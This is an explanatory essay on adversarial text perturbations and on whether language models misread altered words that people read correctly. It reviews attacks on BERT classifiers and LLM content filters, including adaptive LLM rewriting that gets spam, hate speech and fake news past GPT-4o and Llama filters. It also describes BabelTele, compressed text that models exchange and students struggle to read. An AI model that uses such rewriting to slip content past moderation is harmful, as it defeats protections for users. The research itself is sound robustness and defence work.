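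Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples may be ordinary generalization errors on the manifold. The apparent conflict with Nguyen and Luu arises because the two teams are describing different things. Yang and colleagues treat any text made from permitted synonyms as natural, and they don't measure embeddings. Nguyen and Luu measure the model's representation of the text, which can be unusual even when a person might write that text.

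Other findings also suggest that many failures are specific to the target model. When Wang and colleagues gave BERT news stories altered to mislead older networks, it performed well. Like a human reader, BERT was given texts that nobody had chosen for their effect on it. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) cites studies in which random changes to the input made a large share of adversarial examples harmless. If a model failed only because it lacked the link between "superb" and "sterling", it is hard to see why changing other words at random would help so often.

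Nobody appears to have run an equivalent search on readers, which would mean showing many people hundreds of versions of the same review and keeping the one that most of them misread. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, people searched much more efficiently than the algorithms, but they were trying to fool a classifier. Readers do have weaknesses that such a search could find, since they are prone to the Moses illusion and mislabel some unaltered reviews.

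The unequal comparison explains much less of the gap for misspelled text. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, even typos in random words sharply lowered BERT's accuracy, while people could restore text with far more altered characters. Models therefore have a disadvantage with misspellings that doesn't depend on how researchers choose the texts.

For synonyms, the prediction is that the gap would nearly close if readers and models were given the same random replacements. If missing association were the main cause, models should still do clearly worse than readers, because they would lack the links for random synonyms too.

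### Which explanations can be true together

Rarity fits well with missing association and may even cause it, since a model has little chance to learn what a rare word is related to. Rarity alone can also hurt a model's performance, as when two familiar words form an unfamiliar pair. The off-manifold explanation is compatible with missing association as well, because it leaves open what moved the model's representation off the manifold. The cause could be a word that the model can't connect with praise.

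If misleading cues cause an error, missing association isn't needed to explain it, because a model can connect two words and still give them different weights. The unequal comparison would explain most of the gap on synonyms without missing association, because even a model with good but imperfect connections would fail often if someone searched for its worst cases. The comparison doesn't explain why one replacement makes the model fail and another doesn't, which could be due to any of the other causes.

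None of these other explanations can replace missing association for disguises like "take clothes" for "naive". The phrase is probably rare in reviews and may give the text an unusual embedding, but a model would still have to connect it to "naive" through translation and sound to work out what the writer meant.

The studies above mostly test defences, several of which would help under more than one explanation. The experiments in the table would more directly distinguish each explanation from missing association.

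| Explanation | Experiment | Its prediction | Prediction if only associations are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sequences | Use common and rare replacements that the model links equally closely to the original | Rare ones cause more errors | Both cause equally few |
| Misleading cues | Add a cue word and replace nothing | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Off-manifold embeddings | Use familiar words in an unusual kind of text and replace nothing | Errors increase with distance from natural embeddings | Distance makes no difference |
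| Unequal comparison | Give readers and models the same random synonyms | The gap nearly closes | Models still do clearly worse |

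## Do current large language models still fail where people succeed?

Most of the failures described so far occurred in fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT. LLMs are also DNNs, but they are much larger, have learned from far more text and get their task from written instructions. A result for one kind of model is weak evidence about the other, and recent papers don't always make it obvious which kind they tested.

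### Two early results

*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested whether LLMs could read words whose letters were in random order. The hardest version scrambled every word, so that "A superb cast lifts a dull plot" might become "A bpuers tsac tfisl a lldu tlop". The first task was to restore the original sentence. If D is the edit distance between two texts, the score amounts to

recovery = 1 − D(restored, original) / D(scrambled, original)

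GPT-4 scored 95% even on the hardest version. At that rate, if a scrambled sentence was 40 edits away from the original, GPT-4's reconstruction would be about two edits away. Most other LLMs of the time had difficulty with text this badly scrambled.

Scrambling a word changes its tokens completely, so GPT-4 must have learned a lot about the letters that make up its tokens. The paper does not explain how, because outsiders had no access to the model's internals. People might well do worse on the same sentences, because displaced letters slow readers most at the start of a word, and any letter in these words could move.

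In a second task, the models answered questions about scrambled passages, and GPT-4 kept a very high proportion of its original accuracy. This task is closer to ordinary reading because the model has to use the text, not just repair it. But the errors in a passage full of scrambled words are easier to notice than a single misspelling in a long review.

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, tested models' embeddings rather than their answers. They altered film reviews and English written by learners with misspellings, typing slips, scanning errors, missing words, synonyms and other changes, combining up to five kinds of change in one text. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered versions. The model they call GPT was text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that produces embeddings and doesn't write text.

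| Text and number of kinds of change | OpenAI's model | Llama 3 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, five | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Learners' essays, one | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Learners' essays, five | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Learners' single sentences, one | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Learners' single sentences, five | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that LLMs are robust, apart from Llama 3, which they suspect handles short texts badly. This doesn't follow, because stable embeddings evidently don't guarantee stable answers. In their results, BERT's embeddings were as stable as those of OpenAI's model, yet TextFooler made a fine-tuned BERT misclassify most film reviews from the same collection. The changes Singh and colleagues tested also included replacing words with their antonyms, and an embedding that hardly moves when "good"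 becomes "bad" doesn't capture an important difference in meaning.

In the same study, GPT-4 corrected sentences written by learners of English. Three annotators compared its corrections with human ones and preferred GPT-4's about 73% of the time on one collection of sentences and 68% on the other. GPT-4 sometimes changed too much, despite a prompt to change as little as possible. For example, it translated the French "frigo" and the Italian "amianto" in one learner's English sentence as "fridge" and "asbestos" without being asked to.

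### Staying correct when nobody mentions the errors

A request to correct a sentence implies that the sentence probably contains errors. Gibson and colleagues found that readers also depart from the literal wording more readily when they expect errors. A model that corrects a sentence also writes out the corrected text, which it can then use. A model that has to choose a label immediately has neither advantage. It might be able to correct "herat" to "heart" and still fail to use that connection when it classifies a review.

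One way to find out would be to give an LLM the same altered question three times: without comment, with a warning that the text may contain errors, and with an instruction to restore the text before answering. If the warning alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, the model must already have had the connection but not used it. If accuracy stayed low even after the model tried to restore the text, and the restored words were wrong, a missing connection would be the better explanation.

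*Brittlebench* (2026) comes closer to the case where nobody mentions the errors. It applies changes such as typos, split words, extra spaces around punctuation and paraphrases to questions from six multiple-choice tests on general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. According to the summary in *perturber*, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

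The 63% figure in *Brittlebench* presumably counts cases in which at least one pair of models swapped places. For the kinds of change with the highest figures, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.88 to 0.91 when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.95 to 0.97 when it also gave worked examples (1 would mean an identical order). The rankings couldn't have agreed this closely if any given pair had swapped 63% of the time. Models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a very small change.

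The losses were larger when the model had to write out a program or a solution. *Brittlebench* tested both Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems and on school mathematics problems. Across all the perturbations, accuracy fell by 20.75, 21.29 and 23.60 percentage points in three of the four tests. It rose by 1.36 points in the fourth, where one family of changes to the prompt raised accuracy by 11.83 points.

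An improvement of that size suggests that some of the sensitivity has little to do with understanding altered words. The original prompt may not have been the best one for the model. In a programming problem, a changed letter can also alter a name that the program has to use, so some losses don't come from misreading the text.

The strongest model named in these results is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Reasoning in writing before answering made it more robust on most of the tests, though not all. This fits the idea that a model can learn a connection without always using it, since written reasoning can help it work out what an odd word stands for. But reasoning can also help by letting the model check its answer, whatever caused the first mistake.

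*perturber* adds individual examples from school science questions, in which only the question was changed and not the answer choices. A doubled space, a typo or the swap of one easily confused word for another was enough to turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Because the developers chose which twelve examples to print, the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

Swapping easily confused words hardly changed the overall accuracy of any model in the test, yet it changed about fifty of each model's answers, with about as many becoming correct as becoming wrong. Overall accuracy therefore understates the instability. The models were probably nearly undecided on many of the affected questions, and a person unsure of an answer might also choose differently on another day. The test also gave the models no opportunity to reason, because it only compared the probabilities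 they assigned to the answer choices.

The check on meaning is weak too. Another LLM, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether each change preserved the meaning. The model accepted 74% of the word-level changes in a separate evaluation of the software. It also accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which almost certainly has a different meaning.

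These drops in accuracy do not yet establish a gap between models and people, because readers also lose accuracy on altered text, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found. A fair comparison would need people's answers to the same altered questions.

### An attack that succeeds 99.70% of the time

The most striking recent success rate comes from *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), in which an attack changed a BERT classifier's answer on 99.70% of long film reviews, with an average of 27.49 queries per review. The classifier was a 12-layer model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 reviews. They also attacked two older and simpler networks, with success rates of up to about 99%. The paper's summary opens with the weaknesses of large language models, so a reader could easily mistake the BERT result for one about LLMs like GPT-4.

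The low number of queries depends on extensive earlier work. Before the test, a program attacked reviews containing each of 200 common words and recorded which replacements changed the answer. It then ranked the replacements in a dictionary, partly by how often they worked. The best result also came after 2,000 practice attacks on other reviews from the test collection. Without this practice, the attack succeeded 98.51% of the time with 29.11 queries. It succeeded 97.73% of the time with 31.22 queries when it had no practice and the dictionary came from a similar model instead of the target.

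Five English teachers labelled 100 of the altered texts and, on average, gave 95.6 the original label. But they rated the similarity of the altered and original texts at only 3.6 out of 5, and often called the altered sentences "clunky" or "unnatural". As in the earlier studies of TextFooler, readers could still tell the reviewer's verdict but lost some of the detail.

Here a model clearly fails where people succeed, but the model is old and the search is designed to find its weakest points. Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective replacements for the same word differed between BERT and the two simpler networks. They also found that BERT correctly classified many altered sentences with very unusual word pairs and misclassified some fluent ones. The failures therefore depend on the model, and odd wording alone doesn't explain them.

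### Small edits and complete rewrites

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two general LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as filters for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, without extra training for these tasks. One attack made fixed kinds of change, such as typos, inserted characters, synonyms and paraphrases. Another had LLMs rewrite each message repeatedly, based on why the filter had caught the previous version. The table gives the attack success rates.

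| Type of message | GPT-4o, fixed changes | GPT-4o, adaptive rewriting | Llama-3-70B, fixed changes | Llama-3-70B, adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.00% | 51.51% | 0.00% | 63.54% |
| Spam, second collection | 0.00% | 47.36% | 0.00% | 61.28% |
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 96.81% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 86.00% |
| Fake news | 1.15% | 65.48% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

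The fixed changes almost never worked, even though Sultana and colleagues had removed the limits that normally keep such changes small. This is the best evidence here that ordinary typos and synonyms no longer mislead a general LLM on a simple labelling task. However, the messages were blatant examples, so the rest of the text was usually enough to identify the right label. The same reason seems to explain why two LLMs withstood changes to Huang and Chen's offensive posts in 2024. A film review whose verdict depends on one adjective would be a harder test.

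The fixed changes are also a much weaker test than a TextFooler search, so the figures near zero for GPT-4o can't be compared with the success rates against BERT in 2019. Sultana and colleagues point out that such word-level searches need confidence scores, which modern LLMs don't supply, though PivotAttack needs only the label.

The high success rates for adaptive rewriting would be alarming if the rewritten messages kept their original meaning, but no human raters checked whether they did. Instead, an LLM scored the similarity of each pair of texts from 1 to 10, and the attack's threshold for accepting a rewritten message was 6 or 7, depending on the model. An LLM judge can be better at detecting opposite meanings than TextFooler's filter, the Universal Sentence Encoder. For two sentences calling the same project a complete success and a complete failure, GPT-4o gave a similarity score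 of 1, while the encoder gave a cosine similarity of 0.82.

But the judges' scores were also too high. Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts and found what they call "neutralizing effects". Rewriting made hate speech and toxic comments less aggressive, and often removed the slang that made them offensive. It sometimes replaced links and phone numbers in spam with placeholders. In one fake news item, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which might be true. As a judge, Llama-3-70B also gave high scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original.

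A filter that stops flagging a comment after someone has removed the insults may be working properly. In some of the attack's successes, then, the model's answer is correct, especially for hate speech and toxic comments, where the offensive wording is much of what the label describes. The spam results are more worrying, because a politely worded message can still serve the sender's purpose. Human readers would need to judge how many of the successes are real errors, as they did with TextFooler.

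Adaptive rewriting also has little to do with semantic association. It changes the whole message, so there is no single replacement word for a reader or a model to connect with the original word. At most, it shows that an extensive search can still find texts that LLMs misjudge.

### Text that models read better than people

Most experiments start with text that people can read and look for changes that make a model fail. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, instead told LLMs to compress documents for another LLM and to ignore whether a person could read the result. The output, which they call BabelTele, mixes several languages with abbreviations, emoji and mathematical symbols. In one example, a Chinese court judgment became a page of fragments in English and Chinese, joined by arrows and equals signs.

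The comparison with people used ten long passages with three multiple-choice questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the compressed BabelTele versions and then answered the questions. University students answered the same questions in paid questionnaires. The students did worse with BabelTele than with the original passages and found it harder to read, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Gemini was reading text that it had written itself, and the test had only thirty questions. Few students can read all the languages that BabelTele draws on, so their difficulty may come from not knowing the words rather than from failing to connect them. The passages and questions had been public since 2022, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test Gemini without a passage, so they can't rule out that it could answer some questions from its training data.

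A larger test with 214 questions deals with the first weakness by having models read one another's compressed text. The table gives the accuracy of three models as readers, and the column headings name the model that wrote the text.

| Reader | Original text | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.2% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT | 94.4% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% |
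| DeepSeek | 94.4% | 83.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 69.6% |

GPT and DeepSeek could use the BabelTele text that Gemini had written, so it is evidently not a private code. It is not lossless either, since Gemini lost about nine points on its own versions and more on Kimi's. Part of the loss probably comes from missing information rather than poor reading. In a related test, Gemini removed more than 95% of the text and GPT-5.4 about 75%, and all three readers did better with GPT-5.4's longer versions.

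BabelTele isn't a perturbation in the sense used here, since nobody tried to keep it readable for people, but it bears on the idea that models fail when word sequences are rare. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so higher values mean more surprising text. For Llama-3-8B, the average was 9.63 on the original passages and 176.60 on BabelTele. Seven other models showed similar increases. A capable LLM can thus still answer questions from extremely unusual text, so rarity alone can't be enough to make such a model fail.

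### Does the same answer mean the same kind of reading?

Even if an LLM and a person both read "herat" as "heart", they may do it in different ways. Research on ordinary reading gives reason for this caution. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to each word with the time people spend reading it. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as people do should help to explain their reading times.

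Among earlier models, those that predicted the next word more accurately also fitted people's reading times better. Studies from about 2022 onwards found the reverse. Oh and Linzen show that the fit improves with a model's accuracy up to a point and then worsens, both in reading times for short stories and articles and in eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials. They argue that LLMs have become too good at prediction to resemble human readers.

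One reason is what the models retain from training. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. An LLM can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers can't. The other reason is that an LLM can access all the earlier words that fit in its input, whereas people soon forget the exact wording.

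Sentences that mislead people cause LLMs less trouble, perhaps because the models can keep several interpretations available at once. Readers stumble on "The old man the boat" when they discover that "man" is a verb, but the probabilities LLMs assign to its words predict only mild difficulty. LLMs also make fewer mistakes than people about which noun a verb should agree with.

These differences could matter for perturbed text. In noisy-channel terms, a stronger predictor has a better estimate of P(intended). If a sentence says that Elvis Presley was born in "Tpuleo", an LLM may already give "Tupelo" a high probability before it reaches the misspelling, and then it needs the letters only as confirmation. Someone who has never heard of the town has to work from the letters alone and may not recover the name. Even when the model and the person both produce "Tupelo", they may have used different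 evidence.

*Word Form Matters* (2025) describes human readers as moving flexibly between a word's form and its context, while LLMs seem to depend mainly on form. It is therefore too simple to say that LLMs read scrambled words by prediction and people by spelling. The paper also criticises earlier studies of LLMs and scrambled text for comparing only inputs and outputs. GPT-4's 95% recovery comes from such a comparison, so it shows what the model can do but not how.

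Oh and Linzen's evidence concerns ordinary text, and a poor match with reading times doesn't rule out shared associations. LLMs reproduce many of the word associations that people give. A more direct test would check whether people and LLMs have difficulty with the same misspellings. People should find "ehart" harder than "herat", because the displaced letters come at the start. If LLMs also made more errors on the kinds of misspelling that people find harder, that would be some evidence of similar processing. If they made equally few errors on both kinds, they would be matching people's answers without sharing their difficulties.

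### What LLMs mean for a claim about all DNNs

The semantic-association explanation is usually stated as a claim that DNNs in general can't connect altered words with the originals. LLMs are DNNs, so a single LLM that reliably makes this connection is enough to refute that claim. GPT-4 did this for scrambled spelling in 2023. When the words are connected by meaning instead of spelling, LLMs can rewrite attacked text well enough to help a weaker classifier, although they don't always recover the original words.

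The comparison with BERT strengthens the point, because BERT and today's main LLMs all use variants of the Transformer, which computes each token's embedding from the other tokens in the text. They differ in size, in the amount and kind of training, and in whether the final task is to write text or to choose a label. The Transformer design therefore doesn't rule out whatever BERT lacked for handling unfamiliar misspellings. The results of the other LLMs that struggled in 2023 support the same conclusion, since those models were LLMs too and still fell far behind GPT-4.

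The narrower claim, that small classifiers trained on one task lack some connections or underuse them, still stands. The attack by Enhos and colleagues shows how badly such a classifier can fail. But the claim is about a particular model and its training, so better training or a larger model could make it false.

LLMs can succeed at one task without being robust in general. The changes in *Brittlebench* still reduce their accuracy, and a model that can restore a scrambled sentence on request may still answer incorrectly when one word in a long question is wrong. These failures need not come from missing associations. When a doubled space changes an answer, for example, no word has been replaced, so the model has no altered word to associate with an original.

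Huang and Chen's chains, such as the one from "naive" to "take clothes", are still the most promising place to look for a real gap between people and LLMs. They lowered the accuracy of two Chinese LLMs in 2024, and they require steps through translation and sound that scrambled letters, typos and synonyms don't. To test for a gap, researchers could give current LLMs and bilingual readers the same altered reviews, without mentioning that words are disguised, and afterwards ask both which word the writer meant.
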